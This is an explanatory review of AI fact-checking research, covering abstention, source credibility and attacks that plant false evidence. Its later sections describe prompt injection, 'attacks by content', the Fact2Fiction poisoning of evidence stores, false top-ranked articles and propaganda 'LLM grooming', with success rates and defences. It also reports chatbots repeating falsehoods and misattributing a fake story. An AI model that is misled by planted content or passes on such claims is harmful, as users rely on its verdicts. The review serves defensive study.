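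| Model | Accuracy at first | Immediate sensitivity | Accuracy after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 0.55 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 0.75 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 83.1% | 0.44 | 47% |
| The same Llama, ordinary extra training | 96.2% | 0.11 | 86% |
| The same Llama, trained with evidence removed | 95.7% | 0.99 | 1% |

Ordinary training on claims and evidence made Llama more accurate, but the model barely responded when its evidence was removed. This may be because the training included no claims labeled "not enough information", so the model saw no examples of abstaining.

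The method in the last row, REAL, trains a model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, when the correct answer is to abstain. This barely reduced accuracy on FEVER. On a set of climate claims, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training, but the REAL-trained model more often gave the right label and also cited at least one correct sentence (68.7% against 61.9%).

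The test can be unfair to a model when an article states the same fact twice, because the model may correctly keep its verdict based on the second sentence. The researchers used several models to find such repetitions for REAL's training data, but they couldn't guarantee finding them all. The models tested are also small or old by current standards.

Relying on memory can be the right choice. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a method that asks a model the same question several times with and without the evidence, and uses the stability of the answers to decide whether to trust memory or the evidence. This can protect a model from contradictory search results, but a model's answers can also be stable and wrong, especially about something that changed after its training.

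### Answering only when confident

A system can also avoid mistakes by declining to answer when it is unsure. Researchers call this selective prediction. It has a cost, because some of the answers it withholds would have been right. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends reporting two numbers separately:

coverage = claims answered / all claims

risk = wrong answers / claims answered

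Plain accuracy hides this trade-off by counting every withheld answer as a mistake. Suppose a system checks 100 claims and gives each verdict a confidence score:

| Answers only if confidence is at least | Claims answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 10 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 2 | 40% | 5% |

A newsroom that publishes verdicts automatically might choose the last row and send the other 60 claims to a person. One that uses the system to sort claims might prefer the first row. A withheld answer differs from the label "not enough evidence" because it reflects only the system's low confidence in its own verdict and doesn't describe the evidence.

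*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested an agent on 95 claims, each either true or false, and allowed it to answer "uncertain". The agent used GPT-5.4 with web search, scholarly search and a tool for running code. It gave a verdict on 89 of the claims (93.7%) and got 87 of those right (97.8%).

However, the same model with ordinary web search and no option to abstain answered all 95 claims and got 93 right (97.9%). With only two mistakes, it must have been right on at least four of the six claims on which the agent abstained. So abstaining didn't help here, probably because the claims were too easy, since GPT-5.4 got 96.8% even without any tools.

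The trade-off is useful only if confidence is a good guide to correctness. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Language models tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it, according to research cited in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). One remedy is to train a calibrator, a small separate program, on past cases to predict whether a verdict is right.

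*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) checks Wikipedia claims by generating 16 possible verdicts and picking one with the help of a model that compares claims with passages. It answers "uncertain" if a calibrator's score is below 0.60. Its accuracy on FEVER was 84.7% with the calibrator and 77.5% without it.

The calibrator was least useful when the search had failed. Dixit and Pandey examined 250 mistakes and found that failed searches were the most common cause, usually because the system had retrieved a page about the wrong person, place or thing. The system was also most confident about these mistakes. If it retrieves the budget of a different town called Alder, the figures may match the bus claim, and nothing in the passage will lower its confidence. Dixit and Pandey deliberately sampled mistakes across a range of confidence levels, so the proportions may differ from those among all the system's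 mistakes.

To choose a threshold, a developer can test the system on claims with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate at each threshold, then picks the threshold at which the system answers the most claims while that estimate stays under a chosen limit. The guarantee applies only to claims like those in the test, so a threshold set on political claims may allow too many errors on medical ones.

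Small changes to the instructions can also affect how often a model reaches a verdict. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can spot faulty citations, rewording the instructions raised the share of cases that Claude Sonnet left undecided from 2.0% to 8.7%.

### What to measure before adding more search

A developer can find out where a system's wrong verdicts arise with a few inexpensive tests. Most need only a set of claims with reference evidence and a record of each run.

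1. **Give the judge the reference evidence directly.** The resulting accuracy is a rough estimate of what better searching could achieve. If it is hardly higher than the system's current accuracy, the problem is the judge, the rules or the labels.
2. **Check which passages reach the judge.** Compare them with the reference evidence at three points: in the store, in the search results and in the text the judge reads. Matching passages is better than matching whole pages, because the system may retrieve the right page and miss the relevant paragraph.
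3. **Save the verdict before and after every rule.** Count how many correct verdicts each rule removes and how many mistakes it fixes, and repeat the count after changing the model.
4. **Test the judge without evidence, and again after deleting the passages it cited.** If the verdicts stay the same, good scores on old claims may not carry over to new ones.
5. **Score each label separately.** If the system can withhold answers, report coverage and risk as well.
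6. **Run the unchanged system at least twice.** With a hundred claims, Pavlíček and colleagues could distinguish two controllers only if one got about eight to twelve more claims right than the other. A new controller that gains three points on such a test may have gained nothing, so the developer should test it on more claims, including some that played no part in building the system, and count the extra model calls.

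## How reliable is the evidence that agents find on the open web?

A judge that reads every passage correctly will still give a wrong verdict if the passages are false. Tests that supply reference evidence mostly hide this problem because human annotators have already picked the pages. An agent on the open web depends on the pages a search engine ranks highly and the sites it can access, and it often has little information about who wrote a page or what sources the writer used.

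### Which sites let AI programs in

Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists which automated programs may visit and which pages they should avoid. A site's owner might use it to tell GPTBot, one of OpenAI's crawlers, to stay off the whole site. Compliance is voluntary, so a program that ignores the file can still load a page unless the site's server blocks the request.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, classified by their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. Among sites that had a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have a file, and the shares among all working sites were about 58% and 7%. The share for reputable sites had been 23% in September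 2023. Popularity doesn't explain the whole gap, since ten of the 14 most visited misinformation sites set no limits on AI crawlers.

The researchers also tested whether sites actually turn crawlers away. They requested each homepage under a neutral name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers:

| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Refused ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
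| Refused Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Refused both | 16.9% | 9.8% |

The gap is far smaller here, and for ClaudeBot it disappears. Only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both crawlers had a matching rule in its robots.txt file, so some of these refusals may come from general security settings rather than a decision about AI.

The difference in the files therefore matters only for programs that obey them. Earlier research cited by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that major crawlers generally obey the files when their operators promise they will. It also matters which program a site bars. GPTBot collects training data, while ChatGPT-User opens pages in response to a person's question, which is closer to what a fact-checking agent does. In May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites barred ChatGPT-User, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites.

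This plausibly tilts the evidence towards worse sites, but the study didn't measure whether it affects what models write or the verdicts they reach. An agent that can't open an article in one newspaper may find the same facts in another, or in a copy of the article on a different site.

### What chat assistants cite

Audits of cited sources give a more direct picture. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They put each claim to four assistants in six wordings, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who believed it. They used the assistants' ordinary websites with search switched on, then looked up each cited site's rating:

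| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Credible | Not credible | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

Most of the remaining sources had mixed ratings, a group that included social media. The percentages leave out sites with no rating.

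Even at a rate of 2%, GPT-5 cited so many sources that about one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. Across the four assistants, the share of credible sources fell steadily as the number of sources rose. This could be a coincidence with so few assistants, but it would make sense if search results get worse further down the list. In that case, an agent that keeps searching may be adding weaker evidence.

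The share of non-credible sources also varied by subject. For GPT-4o, it was 1.3% on health and 4.6% on the war in Ukraine. On the war, the four assistants together cited roughly 130 disinformation sources, about three quarters of which were connected to Russian propaganda outlets. The wording of the question mattered less. GPT-4o cited non-credible sources slightly more often for the user who believed the claim than for the one checking it (2.7% against 1.8%), but the margins of error overlap, and Perplexity showed no such difference.

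Vykopal and colleagues had a language model split each answer into single statements and compare them with the cited pages, because a citation count doesn't show how much of an answer depends on a bad source. The pages supported between 74% and 86% of the statements. When a Qwen Chat answer cited at least one non-credible source, around 60% of its factual statements rested on such sources.

These results probably overstate how well the assistants perform. Every claim came from a published fact-check, and the assistants cited at least one fact-checking site in between 63% and 90% of conversations. For a claim that nobody has checked, an assistant would have to rely on other pages. The results are also limited to assistants from 2025.

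In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real questions that people had asked chatbots. Of the rated sites that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retrieved, 63% to 77% were highly credible and at most 4.1% had low credibility. GPT-5.4 had the best-rated sources and used the fewest different sites, 802 for factual questions compared with 5,844 for Claude.

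Searching didn't reliably make the models' answers more accurate. With search, Gemini's factuality score rose from 0.867 to 0.916, GPT-5.4's barely changed (0.890 to 0.896), and Claude's fell from 0.878 to 0.852. An automatic fact-checker scored the answers against evidence it found through Google, so it could have counted a common web error as correct.

### What a site's rating leaves out

All of these percentages depend on Media Bias/Fact Check, a US organisation whose volunteers follow a published method. Its ratings aren't arbitrary. They have a correlation of 0.81 with those of NewsGuard, another rating service, according to research that Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) cite in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*

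The first limitation is that credibility ratings cover only some of the sites that models retrieve. The ratings that Vykopal and colleagues used cover around 8,000 sites, mostly Western and English-language ones. In Ceron and colleagues' test, Claude retrieved 11,201 websites for the factual questions, but its credibility figure is based on 2,234 citations. The researchers deliberately excluded shops, blogs and social media, and they couldn't score unrated sites. A figure like "67% highly credible" therefore describes only the rated part of what a model reads.

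For claims from Kenya or Nigeria, a filter that drops unrated newspapers may exclude the only reporters who were there. Keeping every unrated newspaper leaves the agent without help judging their reliability, which is where it needs help most.

The second limitation is that a rating covers a whole site, while a claim depends on one page. Alder's city website might carry both the yearly accounts, which are the best evidence on bus spending, and the press release, which is among the worst. Any single rating would be wrong for one of them. The problem is even clearer with Facebook and the blogging platform Medium. Anyone can post on them, yet each has a single entry in the dataset that Eldifrawi and colleagues built from these ratings. This may partly explain why, in the tests by Tian and colleagues described earlier, average source quality didn't predict when searching would help.

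### Judging an unfamiliar site

When a site has no credibility rating, an agent could ask its own model to judge it. Eldifrawi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 on 60 sites, half of them new, split evenly between low, medium and high credibility. The model put 55.7% of the sites in the right group, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

Asking several models wouldn't help much. In an earlier audit by Yang and Menczer, nine models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only about 0.50 with experts' ratings, which suggests that the models make many of the same mistakes.

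Eldifrawi and colleagues' own method never sees the site's name. A language model reads a sample of the site's articles and judges whether each one is accurate, politically biased or propagandistic, and whether its headline is honest. It checks accuracy by searching Google. The system then adds up the judgments, giving recent articles more weight:

weight = 1 / (year of the newest article − year of this article + 1)

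A simple classifier turns the totals into a rating. It rated 55 of the 60 sites (92%) correctly. The share of accurate articles mattered most, and web page design didn't matter.

The errors examined all came from sites with fewer than eight articles. For act.tv, the system had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article had a weight of 1 and the others 1/10 each, so it made up 1 / 1.4, or 71%, of the result. The model wrongly judged that article accurate, which raised the site's rating from medium to high. For Fox News, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates as having low credibility, the system had only one article. It was accurate and neutral, so the system rated the site highly credible.

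This method is too slow to run during a fact-check, because rating one unfamiliar site requires checking eight or more other articles. It would suit a developer who wants to rate thousands of sites in advance. Its success is also measured by agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check, so it extends that organisation's judgments, and any bias in them, to new sites.

### Background checks in words

A written background check gives the judge reasons as well as a score. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026), in *MEDIAREF*, reproduce one for Rebel News, a Canadian outlet. It covers the site's founder and owner, its income from advertising, subscriptions and donations, examples of its loaded wording, and a list of claims that fact-checkers have found false or misleading. With this information, a judge could trust the site on what its own founder said but distrust it on vaccines, which a single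 rating doesn't allow.

Models aren't yet good at writing these checks. Nichols and colleagues collected 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, had eight models write a check for each outlet, and compared the results with the human-written checks on Media Bias/Fact Check. The models' checks included only 24% to 30% of the facts in the human-written checks and conflicted with 5% to 11% of those facts. Giving the models the documents raised the share of facts they included by at most about three percentage points.

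Local newspapers were the hardest to check. Two of the researchers rated how informative a sample of 108 checks were, and 71% of the 34 checks on local outlets scored 0 or 1 out of 3. One model's output stated that there was "no public record" of the *Jackson Sun* failing a fact-check, which means little if no fact-checker has ever examined the paper.

The study measured the quality of the checks and didn't test whether they lead to better verdicts.

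### Which source wins when two disagree

Even an accurate description of a source is useful only if the judge takes it into account. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, organisation or building. The tables were identical except for one value, such as the location of a headquarters. The model had to pick a value, first with no sources named and then with each table attributed to an invented source. The researchers measured the effect of the sources like this:

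source preference = probability of value A with sources named − probability of value A without

If a model gives value A a probability of 0.50 at first, and 0.65 once A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Because the names and facts were invented, the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about real outlets.

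Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users, and government agencies generally came first. They also favoured newspapers with more readers and users with more followers. This preference is a sensible default, but for the Alder claim it would put the city's press release ahead of a blogger who had read the accounts.

When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 5%, although nothing in the tables showed which value was right.

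The preference for official sources was also easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against the same social media value presented in three ways:

| How the social media value appeared | Average change in preference | Which value the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables from two different users | 33.9 points | social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | government |
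| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | social media |

Reading the same table twice changed the answer, even when the table came from the same user both times. The number of people supporting the value had little effect.

Telling models to weigh credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore their original preference. Extra training worked better. With training and a prompt about credibility, a small Gemma model's response to a repeated table with no source fell by 79%, but it also lost about a quarter of its original preference for the government source.

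The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first. A stronger agent that reasons before answering might notice the repetition. But repeated text is common in web evidence, so a developer should test whether the judge notices it before trusting the judge.

### Why ten copies count as one

Suppose that Alder's press office announces that bus spending has doubled, and ten news sites print the announcement. An agent that searches for the claim finds eleven pages that agree, but all of them rely on the press office.

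How much should they change its mind? Suppose that the press office would make this announcement with a probability of 0.8 if the claim were true, and 0.4 if it were false, because officials sometimes choose flattering figures. The announcement is then twice as likely if the claim is true, so it doubles the odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if true / probability of the evidence if false)

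If the odds start out even, the announcement raises them to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that the claim is true. If ten reporters had each studied the accounts independently and were each as reliable as the press office, their ten reports alone would multiply the odds by 2 ten times, giving 1,024 to 1, or more than 99.9%.

Sites that reprint announcements will reprint this one whether it is true or false, so each copy leaves the odds unchanged. After eleven pages, the chance that the announcement is true is still 67%.

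Pages that repeat a claim often fall somewhere between independent reports and pure copies. A newspaper that called the city's auditor before printing the story adds evidence that a site pasting the same text doesn't. An agent can detect signs of copying, such as identical sentences, the same unusual rounding, the same mistake, or a link back to the announcement. It should record the original source alongside each page so that the judge can count original sources instead of pages.

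AI writing tools make copied reports harder to detect, because a model can reword one announcement ten times so that no two versions share a sentence. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also warn of a loop in which AI-written misinformation enters training data and reappears in new AI-written pages. Schuster and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models tend to favour text written by language models when sources conflict, which would make the problem worse. Neither audit of cited sources counted AI-written pages, so the audits don't show how often assistants rely on such pages.

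### Searching for the other side

If most pages repeat a claim, an agent can search for evidence against it. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) had a model write the opposite of each claim, then searched Wikipedia, PubMed (a medical research database) and Google for both. They gave the most relevant sentences to five open models.

The second search helped a little. With Google results, it raised accuracy on AVeriTeC by 0.8 to 4.2 points across the five models. On LIAR, a collection of PolitiFact claims with six labels, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +1.9 points.

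The design may explain some of this. One of the paper's examples turns "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which is the same claim. Another turns a claim about vitamin B12 deficiency into one about a surplus, which could be true or false regardless of the original. As the paper's formula is written, the system also discards sentences that both searches find, even though these may be the most relevant.

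Combining Google, Wikipedia and PubMed had mixed results. On AVeriTeC, it raised one model's accuracy from 44.4% with Google alone to 57.4% and another's from 44.0% to 52.1%, but made almost no difference for two others. On LIAR, it lowered all five models' accuracy by 9 to 12 points. Wikipedia and PubMed contain little about recent statements by American politicians, and the extra sentences probably distracted the models. Google's advantage on LIAR may also be partly due to leakage, since Biswas and Uzuner didn't filter results by date.

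The models were more confident when all three sources led to the same verdict, and Biswas and Uzuner suggest showing users how much the sources agree. This is useful only if the sources are independent. Google's results can include Wikipedia pages and PubMed abstracts, so two of the three sources may agree because they contain the same text.

For the Alder claim, a negated query would mostly return the press release again because the words are nearly the same, so searching for the city's accounts is still better.

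## What happens when someone plants false evidence for the agents to find?

Alder's press office picked a flattering starting year, and the sites that reprinted its announcement weren't trying to fool any software. But someone could publish a false page because they expect agents to read it. If the agents believe what they read, the false claim alone is enough to mislead them.

### False statements instead of hidden commands

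Security researchers have mostly worried about prompt injection, in which a web page contains a command, such as an order to send money somewhere, and an agent that reads the page obeys it. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that an attacker doesn't need the command. The paper compares two pages that each offer airline tickets for £100. One tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The second page gives no orders, but if the promise is false, an agent that believes it will waste its user's money.

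Prompt-injection filters look for instructions, so they would let the second page through. A filter for lies would be much harder to build, because a false refund offer can have the same wording as an honest one. Developers also can't simply make agents harder to persuade, because an agent that searches the web has to revise its conclusions when it finds good evidence.

Schlichtkrull concludes that any agent acting on web pages needs to fact-check them. He proposes five steps: choose which statements are worth checking, search for other evidence, look into the source, decide whether to believe the statement, and explain that decision to the user. Choosing which statements to check reduces the work. When searching for evidence, the agent could use published fact-checks, which benchmarks block because they can leak the answers.

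To test the idea, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 invented scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4, ten in each of six areas. In every scenario, a research agent had found a deceptive document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. The table shows how often five of the 19 models passed the document on, first without help, then with a sentence refuting it, a critical description of its source, or both:

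| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

Without help, Claude Sonnet 4 was the least vulnerable of the 19 models. Fake charities fooled the models 99.5% of the time on average, while financial scams succeeded 71.4% of the time.

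The fact-checks and warnings worked well, but Schlichtkrull had supplied them, so they were always present and right. A real agent would have to find them. Every document in the test was also deceptive, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. That may explain some of the small Llama model's success, since Llama models tend to be cautious.

### Attacking the fact-checker

Fact-checking agents read the web too, so planted evidence can mislead them. In *FACT2FICTION* (2025), He, Li and colleagues attacked two systems that check a claim part by part, DEFAME and InFact, the winner of the 2024 AVeriTeC contest. Of AVeriTeC's 500 practice claims, they used those that each system had correctly labelled "supported" or "refuted", 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. They then added false passages to each claim's evidence store and counted how often the system switched to the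 opposite verdict.

A store held 823 items on average, so adding 1% meant about eight false passages. The earlier attack in the table is PoisonedRAG, which targets the claim as a whole:

| False passages added | DEFAME, earlier attack | DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | InFact, earlier attack | InFact, Fact2Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| 2% | 40.9% | 52.0% | 43.1% | 54.5% |
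| 4% | 45.0% | 58.4% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

The new attack's reported advantage of "8.9%–21.2%" is in percentage points. The relative gains at the two ends of that range are 27% and 50%.

Splitting a claim into parts gives some protection against the older attack, PoisonedRAG. With 8% false passages, it reversed 57.4% of verdicts in a simple system that searches only for the whole claim, 12 to 15 percentage points more than in the two systems that split claims. For example, a system checking the claim that the actor Sean Connery refused in a letter to appear in an Apple commercial can ask where the story first appeared and find that it came from a satirical site, even if false passages mislead it about something else. Fact2Fiction removes most of this protection by targeting the parts as well.

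The attack also uses the system's published explanation, which shows what evidence the verdict depended on. When there were few false passages, this information made a difference of up to 12.4 points. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because the explanation that lets a reader check a verdict also helps an attacker overturn it.

With 1% added, passages that ordered DEFAME to give a particular verdict reversed 19.3% of its verdicts, while passages that only restated a false claim or denied a true one reversed 17.8%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

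The experiment assumes that the attacker can question the system beforehand and get text into its evidence store. The researchers consider this realistic because developers build such stores from the open web, including sites where anyone can post. But on the live web, a search engine would also have to return the page. The test systems ranked passages by how closely their meaning matched the query, without considering the source's reputation. The results therefore measure how much damage false passages do once they are in the store, but not how often an attacker could get them there.

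He and colleagues tried three defences with 1% false passages:

- Rewording the claim before checking it lowered the reversal rate to 39.4% for both systems.
- Discarding passages that were suspiciously alike lowered it to 26.0% for DEFAME and 26.6% for InFact.
- Looking for unnatural wording didn't work, because the false passages read as naturally as the real ones.

The second defence prevented about two fifths of the reversals, so the paper is a little harsh in calling current defences ineffective. But both systems still gave some kind of wrong verdict on about 47% of the claims.

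### One false article at the top of the results

Researchers can't easily measure such effects on the live web, where nobody knows exactly which pages are false. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had GPT-5 write four artificial internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. Each site had a known credibility score, and 43% scored low. The people, companies and events were invented. The researchers dropped any question that GPT-5 could usually answer without searching, which left 587 questions.

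Six OpenAI models answered each question ten times with ordinary search results, and ten more times with one false article at the top of the first results page. They could search again, up to 100 rounds. The false claim typically appeared only in that article, while several independent articles supported the truth.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary results | Accuracy, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
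| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The two smallest models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost everything wrong in both conditions. People using the same search tool scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, so the questions were answerable. However, the human sample was small and covered only one artificial internet.

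The models hardly reacted to the conflicting evidence. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The models also stayed confident when they were wrong. More searching did not guarantee a correct answer. GPT-5 once made 162 calls to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order.

Shah and Ozgur describe the change as one false article among thousands of truthful ones, but their worlds already contained plenty of misinformation by design. The size of the drop is more surprising because the models had handled falsehoods elsewhere in the results much better. The researchers suspect that models treat the top result as the most reliable, which may explain the drop, but they tested only that position. They also gave every model the same plain instructions, without asking it to compare sources, and all six models are now at least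 a year old. A current agent with better instructions might do better, but a developer shouldn't assume so.

### Do propaganda networks mislead chatbots?

In March 2025, NewsGuard claimed that people were already planting false evidence outside the laboratory. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, reported that ten leading AI tools repeated falsehoods from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, 33% of the time. Some researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for the alleged tactic of flooding the web with material so that language models will absorb it in training or find it by searching. Fact-checking agents are mainly exposed through search.

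Russia isn't the only country suspected of trying to influence chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) recounts a *Guardian* investigation into a fake American think tank, funded by Israel, whose website published more than half a million words in nine days, reportedly to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. Neither this case nor the size of the Pravda network shows how often chatbots repeat the material.

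The 33% figure has not held up well. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones and counting answers toward the 33% even when they flagged a claim as disinformation. The researchers repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. All the citations came from narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard's set and 20 from questions modelled closely on Pravda stories. The researchers attribute them to data voids, topics with so little reliable coverage that a search returns mostly poor sources.

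*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 6,000 questions, five models and nearly 90,000 answers. Even when asked about the Kremlin's favourite narratives, the models agreed with them in fewer than 10% of answers, and the share was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

But GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found far higher rates by asking only about data voids. For example, Russian state media reported that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, but no mainstream outlet confirmed it. Asked eight times whether this had happened, Mistral Large gave answers ranging from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

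The audits seem to contradict each other mostly because they asked different questions and counted different things:

| Audit | Questions about | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Pravda network falsehoods | repeating the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Kremlin claims, many of them obscure | supporting the claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives | agreeing with the narrative | under 10% |
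| GDI | claims with little mainstream coverage | repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5), 71% (Mistral) |
| GDI | the same claims | presenting the claim as true | about 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

For a typical question, then, a chatbot is unlikely to repeat planted propaganda. The risk is much higher for claims that are new, local or otherwise ignored, which often have no fact-check yet. If an agent finds only a propaganda site, it matters little whether the site was made with chatbots in mind.

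*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Most were to open Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as such, though the answers were generally factual. The rate didn't rise before the vote, so the researchers attribute the citations to the way assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign.

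### The NPR and NewsGuard test

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) used newer falsehoods, 15 narratives supplied by NewsGuard that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The team wrote two questions about each, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true, and asked six popular chatbots all 30 in English. An answer counted as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

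The chatbots succeeded about three quarters of the time. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, but all six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it. However, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it, and the story came from a fake video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

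The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's rejected the falsehoods most of the time, Microsoft Bing's failed more often than not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also checked how often ordinary search links left a false story entirely unchallenged. This happened more often than the chatbots failed, but less often than the summaries failed. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context.

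The test was small, with thirty questions, and some chatbots may have found a published rebuttal because NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every narrative. Each chatbot also worked alone to answer a user. Neither this test nor the other chatbot audits examined a team of agents, so the three-quarters figure can't be applied to the systems in earlier sections.

### Which defences have evidence behind them?

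Information about the source helped most in Schlichtkrull's experiment, but he wrote the warnings himself. When models write their own background checks, they leave out most of what human researchers include. A blocklist is a source check that takes less work. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But about the same number of answers agreed with the false claim (10 and 13 of the 34 in the two conditions), perhaps because other pages also made it.

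Searching for independent confirmation should have protected the agents from the false article in the artificial internets, as it did the human participants. Shah and Ozgur propose instructions and training to make agents search this way, but tested neither. An attacker can also fake agreement. When false passages made up 8% of the store in the Fact2Fiction test, they made up 95.1% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved. A system that counted agreeing passages would have given the wrong verdict with high confidence. This is another reason to trace passages to their original sources, though none of these studies tested that as a defence.

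Abstaining is a sensible response to conflicting or unconfirmed evidence, but the attack studies didn't test it separately. DEFAME and InFact could already answer "not enough evidence", yet eight false passages reversed more than 40% of their verdicts. A confidence threshold probably wouldn't have helped much in the artificial internets, where models stayed confident when misled. In a NewsGuard audit described in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbot refusals fell from 31% to 0% between August 2024 and August 2025, while the share of answers with false claims rose from 18% to 35%. The chatbots gained live web search during that period.

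Looking up old fact-checks has better support. In research summarised in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a store of PolitiFact summaries improved models' verdicts far more than web search did. An outsider would also find it harder to add a page to such a store than to the web. But the test didn't include attacks on the store, and a store can't help with a claim that no one has checked.

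Dataset-building agents are vulnerable in a different way. SearchOS, for instance, accepts a value if a program can find the supporting passage on the page, so a planted page would pass. None of these studies planted false values for a team of table-building agents to collect.

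## What happens when people rely on automated fact-checks?

A wrong verdict does more harm when more people read and believe it. Much of the evidence on this comes from X, where anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post, ask "is this true?" and get a public reply.

### Who asks, and about what

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) estimates that Grok and Perplexity received 1.56 million requests in 2025. This figure comes from the paper's September revision, which Wack and Warren cite. The first version, from February 2026, counted 1,671,841 requests. In that version, fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

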